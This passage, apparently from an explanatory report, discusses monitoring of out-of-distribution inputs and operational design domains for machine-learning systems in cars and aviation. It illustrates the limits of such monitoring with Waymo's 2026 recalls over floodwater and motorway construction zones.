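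This kind of monitoring doesn't have to be fast enough to affect the car's driving. Fertig and colleagues argue that their system can do it by recording unusual tracks for the manufacturer to analyse later. A false alarm then takes up an engineer's time instead of causing an unnecessary stop, so many more false alarms are acceptable.

In aviation, Dario and colleagues cite a 2024 concept paper from EASA, the European regulator, that defines the ODD of a machine-learning component as the operating conditions it is designed for. They also cite the paper to support monitoring for OOD inputs. For cars, Sämann and Gross say only that detecting when a vehicle has left the training domain "can be" a requirement for certification.

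Hodge and colleagues argue that a safety case must include evidence that the system will remain safe throughout its life, and that the vehicle therefore has to keep checking the assumptions made during design and record any violations. An embedding check could provide some of that evidence, but engineers would need to test the check itself and justify trusting it.

### Waymo's recalls in 2026

The monitoring studies in this section tested their methods in simulators, on synthetic images or on recorded drives, and none used a production vehicle. Recalls, by contrast, show which conditions have caused trouble for cars already in service.

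On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi drove into floodwater on a San Antonio road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). Waymo later recalled 3,791 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) quotes a report from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which warned that the software could let a car "slow and then drive into standing water on higher speed roadways".

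The software had therefore recognised a hazard. International Business Times UK reports that the regulator also wrote, in its letter of 11 May, that the software could detect the flooding and slow the car but still allowed it to continue. Another alarm would have helped only if it had changed the decision to continue. A monitor for unfamiliar images might not have raised one anyway, since a flooded road can look much like a wet one.

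While it worked on a permanent fix, Waymo in effect narrowed the ODD by restricting where and when its cars could drive. It tightened its weather limits, updated its maps and reduced access to areas at risk of flash floods. This interim remedy reached every affected vehicle by 20 April. Because the restrictions depend on weather forecasts and maps, they can keep a car away from a flood that its cameras would detect too late.

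In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis (TechSpot, *Waymo recalls 3,871 Robotaxis after cars drove into active construction zones*, 2026) because of incidents in motorway construction zones. The cars had driven past signs that closed the slip roads, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. A car could do this because its perception system missed a sign, or because it detected the sign but planned the wrong route. An embedding check could help only with the perception failure, and even then the image might resemble the training images, because cones, barriers and signs are common on ordinary roads, even though together they mean here that the road is closed.
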